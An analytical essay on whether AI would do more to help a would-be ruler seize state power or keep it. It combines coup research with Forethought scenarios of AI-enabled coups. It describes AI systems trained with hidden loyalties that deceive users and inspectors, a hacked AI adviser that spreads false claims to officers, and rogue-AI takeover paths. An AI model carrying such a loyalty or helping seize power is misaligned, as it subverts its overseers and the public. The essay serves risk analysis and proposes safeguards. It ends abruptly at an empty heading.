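# Does AI change the keeping of seized power more than the seizing of it?

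## The claim, and what seizing and keeping power mean

Anyone who wants to rule a country without legal limits has to take control of the state and then keep it. A small force can take a capital in a day, but a ruler stays in office only as long as enough soldiers, police and officials go on obeying. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask how each task would change if machines could do the work of those people. One argument is that AI would help most with keeping power, and another is that it would help most with seizing it.

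Ghana in the 1970s shows how different seizing power and keeping it can be. On 13 January 1972 Colonel Ignatius Acheampong overthrew the elected government of Kofi Busia, who was in London for medical treatment. The coup took a day and met almost no resistance. Acheampong then ruled for six and a half years. In July 1978, as the economy failed and professionals and students protested openly, officers of his own military council forced him to resign and replaced him with another general, Fred Akuffo. Junior soldiers overthrew Akuffo the following June, and an elected president took office in September 1979.

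The people Acheampong's government depended on brought him down. A Fortune commentary (2026) on autocracies that open up their economies describes the same danger, that a dictator who loses the support of strong insiders, such as party officials and officers, risks a coup. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI, also used Ghana as an example in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP. He described a military government that handed power back because dissatisfaction had spread through the society it needed to function, which included its soldiers. Davidson worries that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate.

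### Phases, leaders and regimes

In a *seizure*, a person or group takes control of a state against its rules, whether in a day or over several years. *Consolidation* is the months or years afterwards in which the new ruler removes rivals and gains obedience. *Entrenchment* is the condition in which nobody is likely to remove the ruler or the regime for a very long time. Acheampong seized power and consolidated it well enough to last six years, but never came near entrenchment.

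In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call an institution very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. They mean the probability that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations. This separates a regime's real fragility from an outsider's ignorance, so someone can sensibly put the odds at 50% that a given regime is very stable. Stability can also be partial. A dictatorship might be safe from coups and uprisings but still end if the dictator chose to end it.

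Entrenchment can happen in stages. A dominant group could first secure a few decades of stability, then use that time to secure more. *Lock-in*, the wider term in the paper's title, is the point after which some important feature of the future becomes very unlikely to change. A ruler could be entrenched in one small country, with terrible results for its people, but lock in little for the rest of the world.

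A regime can stay in power after its leader loses it. Ghana's leader lost power in July 1978, but the military council went on governing for almost another year. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for nearly four decades after Stalin died. AI could favour either the leader or the regime, depending on how the machines are designed. Machines that obey a single person protect that person against rivals inside the regime, but they may leave a dangerous gap when the person dies. Machines that serve an office or a written set of aims could keep a regime in power after any leader dies. A claim that AI helps "rulers" keep power should therefore make clear whether it is about leaders or regimes.

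### Three ways to take a state

In a military coup, part of the armed forces seizes power. In an executive coup, also called a self-coup, a sitting leader removes the legal checks on the office, typically by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and moving powers to the executive. Davidson adds a third possibility, a company-led takeover, which he concedes is more speculative.

There are few precedents for a company seizing state power. The best known are the "banana republics", where an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a much poorer country. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had turned its own products on its government, and offered two reasons. Weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and committed to the law, and a state buys from several suppliers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would reduce the need for soldiers,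 and if there were only one or two leading AI developers, fewer companies would have to collude.

A president can argue openly that military machines should obey the commander-in-chief. That would be *singular loyalty*, meaning AI systems openly built to obey one person or small group before law or institutions. A company would more likely need *secret loyalty*, meaning systems that appear to serve everyone but covertly serve one actor. It would therefore face an obstacle that a president does not, since a test invented years later might expose the deception. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, placed AI companies fourth among the actors to worry about, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He admitted that the subject was awkward. On his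 account, the companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

### Why the executive coup blurs the line

A military coup has a date. Acheampong, for example, took power in Ghana between 12 and 14 January 1972. Executive coups are much harder to date. Venezuela, Davidson's main case, was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, but no single day marks the change.

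Seizing and keeping power are also hard to separate because one act can do both. A president who packs the supreme court completes a seizure and disables a body that might later have ended the presidency. In a state that is already autocratic, the two are almost the same task. Davidson remarked that an AI-enabled executive coup in China might amount to cementing the existing system. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes taking over one institution, even a powerful government, from a few people making all the important decisions about the future. The takeover could be an early step towards that outcome, or the last step if wealth and power had already gathered in a few hands.

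Whether AI matters more for seizing power or for keeping it depends partly on when we date the seizure. A president might use AI to watch opponents and to replace officials who refuse illegal orders. Nearly all of this help counts as help in keeping power if we date the seizure to the president's first illegal act, but as help in seizing it if we date the seizure to the moment when no court, legislature or election could any longer remove the president. The later date seems better, because until then the president can still lose office by lawful means and does not have unchecked rule. But this choice affects the answer, because it counts much of what AI could do for an ambitious president as help in seizing power.

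### Where the argument comes from

*AGI and Lock-in*, a Forethought paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let an institution keep power for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. With it, they argue, an institution could store a detailed record of its aims without loss, give every task it needs for survival to machines that share those aims, and suppress any challenger. The paper is about whether this would be feasible, and largely leaves aside how likely anyone is to do it. The argument also assumes that the institution already has military and economic dominance, so it does not cover how someone might gain that dominance.

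Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took up that question in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They argue that AI able to outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber attack would let a very small group, perhaps one person, seize a state, including an established democracy. They name three sources of the danger. Singular loyalty would free leaders from needing to win over human supporters. Secret loyalty could give someone hidden control of a government's or an army's AI systems. Exclusive access would give the few people who had much stronger AI than anyone else an advantage in planning, persuasion and force that opponents could not match. The three reinforce one another. For example, the head of an AI company whose researchers were obedient AI systems could order them to build secret loyalty into the next generation. They stressed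 that all this would require AI well beyond the systems of early 2025.

Forethought's report also claims that a new ruler, once in power, could replace even loyal supporters with machines, and would then have an "unprecedentedly stable" hold on the state. Strikes and civil disobedience might lose their force if machines could do the strikers' work. The report therefore argues that AI could both create a new risk of seizure and make seized power easier to keep, and its case does not depend on which effect is larger. Amodei likewise groups these effects together, writing of AI that could "enable, entrench, or expand" autocracy. The claim that one effect outweighs the other needs a separate argument.

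### Two claims that can be tested

The natural measure of seizing power is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For keeping power, it is the *hazard rate*, the chance that a ruler or regime still in place will fall within the next year. If the hazard rate stays at 10%, the average time in power is 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 years, and a ruler has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. At 1%, the average is 100 years and the chance of lasting ten is about 90%. A constant rate is a useful simplification, since real hazards rise and fall over a reign.

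The first claim, stated exactly, is that AI lowers the yearly hazard of losing power by a larger factor than it raises the chance that a seizure succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raised the chance of success from 5% to 20%, a factor of 4. The claim would be true if AI also cut the hazard from 10% to 1%, a factor of 10, but false if it cut the hazard only to 5%, a factor of 2.

The argument for the claim is that AI could remove the causes of failure in holding power, while taking power would still require a plotter to get past people who control weapons, buildings and computers and have every reason to resist. Forethought's lock-in paper divides internal rebellions into those that a regime's essential supporters launch or permit, and those that could succeed even if those supporters opposed them. Machines loyal to the regime would eliminate the first kind, and a large enough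 gap in power between regime and population would rule out the second. Machines also need not age or die. Amodei similarly argues that present autocracies depend on people to carry out repression, and that people have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Amodei adds that a balance of power between states would not protect their citizens, because each well-armed government could still hold down its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself.

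The opposing claim is that AI changes the seizing of power more than the keeping of it, and it is just as plausible at the outset. Established democracies have been safe from military coups because plotters need soldiers, and the soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be. If AI removed the need for soldiers, it would remove this main protection all at once. A lead in AI may also be short-lived. Someone with exclusive access for six months could use it to take a state, but could not count on it to hold the state for sixty years after rivals had caught up. Some dictators have also held power for decades using only informers and paper files, which leaves AI less to add. It may add less than its admirers expect, too. Jie (Jason) Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), argues that even with more data and better engineering, any system for predicting disloyalty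 must either flag many innocent people and provoke a backlash, or flag few and miss real threats.

The choice of starting case can make either factor look larger. A probability cannot rise above 100%, so an attempt that already had an even chance can at most double its prospects, whereas a hazard rate can keep falling towards zero. Starting with a country where coups often succeed therefore favours the keeping factor, while starting with a mature democracy favours the seizure factor. If the chance of success in a mature democracy rose from one in a thousand to one in ten, the seizure factor would be 100, and the hazard rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.1% to match it.

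Counting only actual attempts also makes the first claim look stronger than it should. Forethought's coup report suggests that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would act only if they were in a position to win. If so, AI could lead to more seizures by prompting more attempts, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. A fair test would therefore compare how much AI changes the yearly chance that *anyone* seizes a given state with how much it changes the yearly chance that whoever has seized it then loses it.

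## How coups succeed without AI

Most military coups are started by a small part of an army, which the rest of the army could in theory defeat. About half succeed anyway. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied why some succeed and others fail, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and records of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh concluded that most officers want to be on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when each officer expects the others to accept it.

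### What an officer needs to know

Soldiers seldom want to kill their own countrymen for either side. The plotters and the government both hope to run the country afterwards, so neither wants a civil war, and whichever side seems to be losing usually surrenders or flees. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the historian Danny Orbach's review of Singh's book, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They thought about their own interests and the safety of their soldiers, and backed whoever looked likely to win.

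Which side is likely to win a coup depends on what officers do, and each officer has to guess what the others will do. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. An army can therefore obey a government that most of its officers hate. As Davidson explained on AXRP, each officer expects colleagues to arrest anyone who rebels, and the colleagues would do so because they expect the same of everyone else. To succeed, plotters have to make officers expect each other to go along with the coup instead.

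This is why plotters have so often headed for the radio station. Singh argues that the content of the broadcast matters as much as control of the transmitter. Speeches about the justice of the cause achieve little, but a plausible claim that the coup is already over and the main commanders have accepted it can be self-fulfilling. Senior generals succeed more often than junior officers because they have more influence over what the rest of the army hears and believes. Davidson describes generals who gather the high command and announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup. Anyone who objects must do so alone, and each person takes the others' silence for consent.

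### A worked example

Suppose an army has 1,000 officers and 100 of them start a coup. Each of the other 900 must decide whether to join. Joining a coup that wins is worth 2 to an officer (a promotion, say), joining one that fails costs 3 (prison or worse), and staying out is worth 0. To keep things simple, let the coup's chance of success equal the share of officers who join. If an officer expects a share *p* to join, then joining is worth

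2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3,

which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.6. An officer will therefore join only if they expect more than 60% of the army to do so.

There are two stable outcomes. If everyone expects only the original 100 to act, *p* is 0.1, joining is worth −2.5, and nobody else joins. If everyone expects the whole army to join, joining is worth 2, and everyone does. Either way, the officers' expectations prove correct, so none of them has a reason to switch. Their preferences are the same in both outcomes. Officers would be indifferent if they expected a share of exactly 60%, but this outcome is unstable because any small change in the expected share would lead them all to join or all to stay out.

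Now suppose the plotters falsely broadcast that the whole high command is with them. Officers think 90% of the army will join if the claim is true, and only the plotters' own 10% if it is false. An officer who gives the claim an even chance of being true expects (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 50% to join, and stays out.

An hour passes and no general denies the claim. If it were true, nobody would deny it. Suppose that if it were false, there was a 50% chance that a loyal general would have denied it by now. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the claim is true rises from one half to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. The officer now expects about 63% of the army to join. That is above the threshold, so all 900 join, and a tenth of the army has taken the state. A single convincing denial would have lowered the expected share back to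 10%.

The claim also has to be public. After a broadcast, every officer knows that the others heard it too, and that they heard no reply. If the plotters sent the message to each officer privately, no officer would know what the others had read.

The army is easier to win over when officers fear ending up on the losing side. If the new rulers would punish officers who stayed out, with a penalty of 1 each, the threshold falls from 60% to 50%. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* makes a similar point about real coups, in which officers can hardly tell whether an attempt will succeed and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

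The example does not explain which of the two stable outcomes an army will end up in, but the model in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) does. In this model, each potential participant gets a slightly different private impression of how strong the regime is. Let *b* be the gain from joining a coup that wins, *k* the loss from joining one that fails, and *θ* the share of the army needed to bring the government down. When the private impressions are almost exact, everyone joins if *θ* is at most *b* ÷ (*b* + *k*), and nobody joins if *θ* is higher.

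With the payoffs above, the cut-off is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. An officer right at the cut-off cannot tell whether colleagues are more or less optimistic, so every turnout from zero to the whole army seems equally likely. The chance that turnout exceeds 40% is then 60%, which is the chance at which joining breaks even. In this version, plotters cannot simply persuade officers that others will join, because those expectations depend on how strong the government is and how much officers stand to gain.

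### Grievance and force as rival explanations

Grievances have a limited effect in the worked example. If anger at the government raised the value of a successful coup from 2 to 4.5, the threshold for joining would fall from 60% to 40%, but officers who expected only 10% to join would still stay out. An older school of thought instead treats a coup as a kind of violent election, which the side with more support wins.

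Niger's failed coup of 29 August 2026 fits this pattern. In *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes an army full of grievances after three years of military rule and worsening jihadist attacks. In 2025 soldiers at one garrison mutinied over poor conditions and short supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. The August rebels included frontline troops from the south-west, where the army had suffered some of its heaviest losses. Their anger helps explain why they rebelled, but they lost within a day.

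Another school, associated with the strategist Edward Luttwak, treats a coup as a battle won by speed, secrecy and skill. Singh's main evidence against this view is the failed Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, called off an attack on the parliament, and soon gave up.

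Two recent failures are better evidence for the battle theory. In Benin on 7 December 2025, soldiers claimed on state television to have removed President Patrice Talon. According to International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025), loyal troops regained control the same day with Nigerian air support and French intelligence. In Niger, *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) quotes a diplomatic source who said that the presidential guard retook an air base with Russian help. Foreign forces took part in both fights. A broadcast aimed at Beninese officers has little effect on a Nigerian pilot, who does not need to guess what most of those officers will do.

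Orbach accepts much of Singh's coordination theory but thinks it neglects ideology and civilians. In Germany in July 1944, plotters assured other officers that the whole army had joined them, but the claim stopped being persuasive once it became clear that Hitler was alive. Both sides believed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against him while he lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. The theory can accommodate these cases, since the emperor's order changed what every officer expected of the others. But the order had that effect only because officers already revered the emperor, which a theory that leaves out ideology cannot explain.

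Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is harder for the theory to explain. The rebels seized a major television station and announced their victory, much as Singh advises. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that no faction can now silence every channel, and that Singh was too quick to dismiss street protest. Foreign governments can also shift expectations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) warns American officials that declaring a coup too early can turn a shaky attempt into a successful one.

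Coordination seems the best general account of the three, because it explains how small forces win and why larger ones sometimes give up without a fight. This account works best where the only armed people who matter belong to one army and decide what to do by watching one another.

### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the standard count. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open effort by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Of 457 attempts, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Among the regions where coups were common, the success rate ranged only from 45.8% in the Middle East to 55.9% in Asia. Attempts have become rarer since the 1960s.

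Later totals are similar. *Coups and regimes*, which draws on the same dataset, lists 491 attempts and 245 successes, or 49.9%. Plotters have succeeded somewhat more often in recent years. Powell and Thyne counted 12 successes in the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010, and *The Military Junta Obsession* (Sayed, 2025) counts at least ten successes and seven failures in Africa since 2020. In their latest update, on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added the attempt in Niger and said that substantial revisions would follow in the coming weeks.

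The success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% if conspiracies are excluded and 41% if they are counted as attempts. Plotters also tend to act when they think they can win, so even an accurate rate of 50% would overstate the chances of a randomly chosen officer who tried a coup.

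Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Their success rate of about 50% therefore measures almost entirely whether plotters can seize power, not how long they keep it. The count also excludes executive coups, so the rate describes military coups and similar plots and is no guide to the odds facing an elected president who wants unchecked rule.

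### Why established democracies see so few attempts

Davidson calls coups very rare in robust democracies but gives no figure, and Powell and Thyne do not count these countries separately. Their closest figure is for Europe, which had 12 attempts in 61 years, four of them successful, compared with 169 attempts in Africa. Some European countries were dictatorships in those years, so the number of attempts in Europe's established democracies must be lower. With so few cases, nobody can say with confidence how likely an attempt in such a country would be to succeed.

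Some of the best-known coup attempts in democracies failed when a leader with recognised authority spoke to the army in public. In April 1961 French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on radio and television and forbade soldiers to obey them. Conscripts heard the speech on transistor radios, many refused to follow the plotters, and the revolt collapsed within days. In February 1981 armed police held the Spanish parliament hostage. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to defend the constitution, and the coup was over the next day. Both democracies were young, with France's constitution dating from 1958 and Spain's from 1978. A long record of elections does not guarantee that a democracy will survive a coup, since Chile had held them for decades when its armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973.

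Baker and colleagues fitted their model to about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Richer, more democratic and longer-lasting regimes faced fewer coup attempts. Regimes were on average less than six years old in years when a coup succeeded, and about 17 years old in years with no coup. They estimate that raising every country's democracy score by one standard deviation, a substantial increase, would have meant about 7% fewer coups. They attribute this to smaller rewards for plotters rather than stronger regimes. But they assume that the number of attempts depends only on the rewards, so they would attribute any fall in attempts to smaller rewards.

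Coordination could also explain the same pattern. In a country where no general has ever taken power, officers expect their colleagues to refuse to join a coup, so a would-be plotter cannot find the first few allies. The army might readily go along with a coup once it was under way, but hardly any plotter gets that far. If so, these countries are safe in large part because few people attempt coups.

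### When Ghana's professionals stopped cooperating

Once the army accepts a new ruler, civilians have little to gain by holding out alone, so most go back to work. This cooperation can later fail, as it did in Ghana. Davidson did not name the coup or the year, but the description best fits Acheampong's government. The officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 also handed power to an elected government in 1969, but they had promised to do so from the start.

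Acheampong had little trouble with the army at first, but he met opposition from professionals whose work soldiers could not do. In mid-1977, with prices roughly doubling in a year, doctors, lawyers and others went on strike and demanded civilian rule. Acheampong proposed a "union government" of soldiers, police and civilians, without political parties, and held a referendum on it in March 1978. The official count gave a majority in favour, but opponents called the vote rigged, the protests continued, and Acheampong lost power that July.

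His successor, Akuffo, allowed parties to form again and scheduled elections. Even the junior soldiers who overthrew Akuffo in June 1979 let the vote go ahead two weeks later. Their leader, Jerry Rawlings, overthrew the elected government at the end of 1981, and the strikers who had helped to force out an earlier military government could not stop him.

Strikes also worked slowly. More than five years passed between Acheampong's coup and the 1977 strike, and the professionals did nothing to prevent the coup. In Ghana, refusing to cooperate did much more to shorten soldiers' time in power than to stop them from taking it.

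### What a plotter lacks

Plotters first need people who will act before success looks likely, and recruiting them is dangerous. If each person approached has a 2% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that it stays secret is about 67% after 20 approaches and about 13% after 100. A senior general can tell fewer people about the plot, because subordinates may follow an order without knowing its purpose.

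Plotters also need other officers to believe that the coup will win, and some armed force to make that believable. Force and belief can partly replace each other. In the worked example, plotters with 10% of the army had to convince the others that their broadcast was at least 62.5% likely to be true. With 20% of the army the figure would be 57%, and with half the army 25%. A modest addition to a small force therefore helps little. With more than 60% of the army, they would not need the broadcast. Few plotters have ever had a force large enough to win alone, because soldiers have to agree to serve in it, and plotters with machines that obeyed orders would not need that agreement.

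## Whether AI could replace the people a seizure needs

Plotters need accomplices to carry weapons, pass on orders, plan, write the broadcasts and find a legal pretext. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access could each let a plotter do without some of these people. The prerequisites differ for each kind of accomplice. A plotter can't replace soldiers with robots, for example, until somebody has built and deployed the robots.

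The expert-level AI assumed in the report could also control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual labourers, and there would be many copies of it. Forethought estimates that if such a system needed no more computation than a human brain, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, all working day and night.

### Machines that openly obey one person

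AI systems loyal to one person would remove the need for soldiers who agree to take part in a coup and for officers who pass orders down to them. In a civilian ministry, such systems would replace officials who might delay an illegal order, refuse it or tell the press. For this to work, the state must have already automated these jobs in part of its army or administration when the plotter acts.

A state might buy machines that obey one person, although Forethought itself expects close scrutiny and pressure for systems that follow the law. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask for obedience. Correct behaviour is also hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each call the other's orders illegal, and few generals would want a robot to decide who is right. In a war, a government may deploy the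 machines before anyone has worked out what they should do in such a case.

The early stages of one of the report's scenarios involve no plot. An army facing a rival power buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which should prevail when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. Forethought points out that current military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for judging legality. If an army replaced those operators but kept the same design, it would lose that check on illegal orders.

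A president on this route still needs a lot of human help, but needs it years before the coup. Engineers have to train robots that obey the commander-in-chief, legislators have to pay for them and officials have to approve the purchase. None of these people has to know about a plot, so they would have nothing to report, unlike an officer invited to join a coup. In the earlier calculation, a plot that approached 100 people had only a 13% chance of staying secret, but a president whose machines were already in service might not have to approach anyone.

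### Machines with a hidden loyalty

Secretly loyal machines would help someone with no authority over the army to seize power. The head of a company, for example, cannot give orders to soldiers and today would have to recruit serving officers. Machines loyal to the company head would take those officers' place, but only if the army had already deployed them widely and its inspectors had missed the hidden loyalty.

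In early 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to train a prominent AI system to deceive its users without anyone noticing. Developers could train AI to deceive, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. Automated AI research could change that, because an executive might no longer need human engineers for the work, and few people would be left to notice it.

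Detection methods will improve too, and the report does not claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one. It warns that inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or may see too little of the system's training data and inner workings. An army that inspects a system only when buying it may also be too late if the company's internal systems already had a hidden loyalty and helped build the product.

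Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent companies, so that a conspirator would have to corrupt all of them or settle for controlling part of the force. That protection weakens if one company is so far ahead that every army wants its systems.

### Sole use of the strongest AI

Exclusive access to advanced AI would replace experts such as strategists, constitutional lawyers, propagandists and weapons designers. This would be possible even if the state had automated nothing, but the plotter would need a large lead over everyone else, since opponents with similar AI could anticipate the plotter's moves.

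Forethought gives several reasons to expect such a lead. Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to compete, and a government might merge the remaining projects into one for security. Inside a project, managers may keep the most dangerous abilities from ordinary staff, while a chief executive or head of state demands unrestricted use. Once AI systems do the research, human researchers no longer need access. Outsiders might not know how strong the systems are.

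A plotter with this advantage could still attempt an ordinary coup with human soldiers. In another of the report's scenarios, most of an army's officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as the captured radio station in Singh's account. It could work better, because officers may trust an adviser they use every day more than a stranger on the air, and because each knows that colleagues use it too. But a general who publicly denied the claim could still make officers doubt it, and the plotters would need soldiers to occupy the buildings.

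Someone trying to seize power could also build a new force in secret. Raising a private army now takes many people and a long time, so the authorities would notice. If AI designed the weapons and robots made them, there might be no engineer or factory worker to inform the police. Forethought suggests that a head of state could misuse procurement rules to build a personal guard. It also imagines a company that has raised trillions of dollars and built a huge robot workforce for ordinary business. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to make weapons. This scenario doesn't require the state's army to have automated anything, but it does require an enormous industrial base, which the company could hardly conceal.

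### Why a tenth of an army might be enough

Davidson argued on AXRP that a plotter would not need to control the whole army, because a loyal tenth might be enough if the rest did nothing. Similarly, according to Forethought's report, a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could prevent other forces from intervening.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the other nine tenths. Suppose a coup's chance of success equals the plotters' share of the forces that actually fight, so that soldiers who stay in barracks help neither side. If the plotters have 10% of the army and a share *r* defends the government, the chance is

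0.1 ÷ (0.1 + *r*).

If nobody defends the government, the coup is certain to succeed. Its chance of success is 83% if 2% of the army defends the government, 50% if 10% does, and 20% if 40% does.

Human troops may refuse to go on with a coup, as many French conscripts did in Algeria after de Gaulle's broadcast. Loyal machines would help the plotters because they would not refuse. If the plotters had 10% of the army and another 10% defended the government, refusals by half the plotters' soldiers would cut the chance of success from 50% to 33%. But even if the plotters had loyal machines, de Gaulle's speech could still have rallied the rest of the army against them, and a tenth of an army usually loses to a determined majority.

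Nobody knows whether human soldiers would stay out of a fight with machines. Their reluctance to kill their countrymen would matter much less against robots. But resisting might be more dangerous, since the robots wouldn't share that reluctance and nobody could persuade them to change sides. Machines could therefore spare a plotter from having to recruit soldiers, but they could make it either harder or easier to keep everyone else passive.

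### Why armies may be slow to automate

Except for the secret build-out, all of the report's routes to a coup with military AI require the state's army to have deployed autonomous machines widely. Steckler (2026), who has commanded a company in the US military, doubts in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that armies will hand over so much control. Steckler is writing about rogue AI, meaning AI that tries to take power for itself. Such a system would have to have power as a goal, be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and be given the opportunity by careless people. It could take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten leaders into ordering their forces to stand down.

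Existing weapons are a hard target for AI. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of its equipment is guarded, needs a crew and is not connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. According to this account, AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most "AI-enabled" drones still have human pilots, and people have to switch them on by hand or load them onto catapults.

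Replacing this equipment could take decades. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler grants that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but thinks it unlikely that everything needed for a takeover would happen.

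These examples are better evidence about peacetime than about war. The American army still had horses in 1940 but was almost wholly motorised by 1945. Ukraine's army, under invasion, made cheap drones central to its fighting within about three years, although people still piloted most of them. Steckler's evidence suggests that an army is unlikely to become largely automated within a few years in peacetime. It is weaker against Forethought's scenarios, in which a war or an arms race speeds up automation.

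### Which obstacles a human plotter would face

Some of Steckler's obstacles disappear when a person is behind the plot. A human plotter already wants power, so nobody has to explain why an AI system would. The plot also doesn't require people to be careless, because a president could automate the army deliberately and openly, citing defence.

Armies' slowness to adopt new technology would hold back human plotters almost fully. A president can order a new generation of weapons, but the legislature has to fund it and factories have to make it. The horses and floppy disks stayed in use even though the leaders of those organisations had the authority to replace them. A company head who hoped to use machines with a hidden loyalty would have to wait just as long for the army to buy them.

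Guards and crews are a bigger obstacle for some plotters than for others. A hacker outside the army cannot drive a tank that needs a crew, however good the hacker's AI. A general can get past the guards and give the crew orders, but the crew must still agree to obey an illegal order. Plotters have always had this difficulty, and AI does not remove it while people still operate the weapons.

The size of the armed forces matters least. A rogue AI would have to defeat or deter a whole military that had every reason to fight it, while a human plotter needs to control the capital and keep most other units out of the fight. Troops on distant bases may be unable to intervene in time. Human plotters could also more easily persuade an army to stand down, because they may have rank and friends in the high command and can offer officers promotion and an amnesty. Armies have often accepted a new human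 ruler, but officers would have much less reason to accept rule by a machine.

This weakens Steckler's argument from many unlikely steps. To use invented numbers, if a takeover by rogue AI needed five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, it would succeed about 3% of the time. If a human plotter could skip two of those steps, the chance would rise to 12.5%.

The steps are probably not independent either, because very fast progress in AI would make several of them more likely at once. Suppose there is an even chance that progress is fast, and each of the three remaining steps has an 80% chance if it is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three happen is 26%, compared with 12.5% if they were independent.

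### Whether a state could come to depend on one company

Steckler describes the view being challenged by quoting the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects governments and militaries to become fully dependent on AI. Cotra (2026) had given the reasons nearly five months earlier in *Could a company overpower nations?*. People will need AI to protect themselves from other people's AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already rely on it to find and repair flaws before attackers can use them. Cotra argues that every military would eventually depend wholly on AI because its rivals did.

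This partly answers the point about slow armies. Bureaucracies can resist a useful new tool for decades, but they have a stronger reason to adopt one if they would otherwise lose a war. The argument does not show how quickly they would adopt it. An army could also depend on AI for planning and defence against hackers long before it gave up human crews, and those crews could still refuse an illegal order.

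Cotra notes that the top few AI companies have been within months of one another, but expects the same gap in time to mean a much larger gap in ability once AI speeds up AI research. If research ran ten times as fast, a company three months ahead would have a lead worth 30 months of progress at the old pace.

*Could a company overpower nations?* describes two ways the leading AI company could threaten the state. It could sell the government AI trained to be loyal to the company or its chief executive. Cotra writes that, in that case, foreign double agents might as well be running the country. Or it could keep its best systems for itself and use them to develop weapons that endanger the American military. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check that they did both.

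Selling the models would address exclusive access, and training them to obey the law would address their loyalty to the company. Another safeguard would be to keep several companies about equally advanced, but Cotra is wary of this because a closer race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe.

Steckler and Cotra disagree largely about timing. Steckler thinks that physical obstacles would take a long time to clear, and that people would become more alert to the danger in the meantime. *Will there be an AI hegemon?*, a LessWrong essay, supports the idea that delay helps the defenders. It argues that if the transition to superintelligence takes ten years, a company is much less likely to reach "escape velocity", the point at which it has outrun other actors' ability to organise against it. It also argues that would-be conquerors such as Napoleon did well while they moved faster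 than their enemies could coordinate, and typically failed once they slowed down. Much therefore depends on whether AI speeds up factories and military procurement as much as research, since a company that accelerates only its research could have brilliant weapon designs but few weapons.

### What the probability estimates measure

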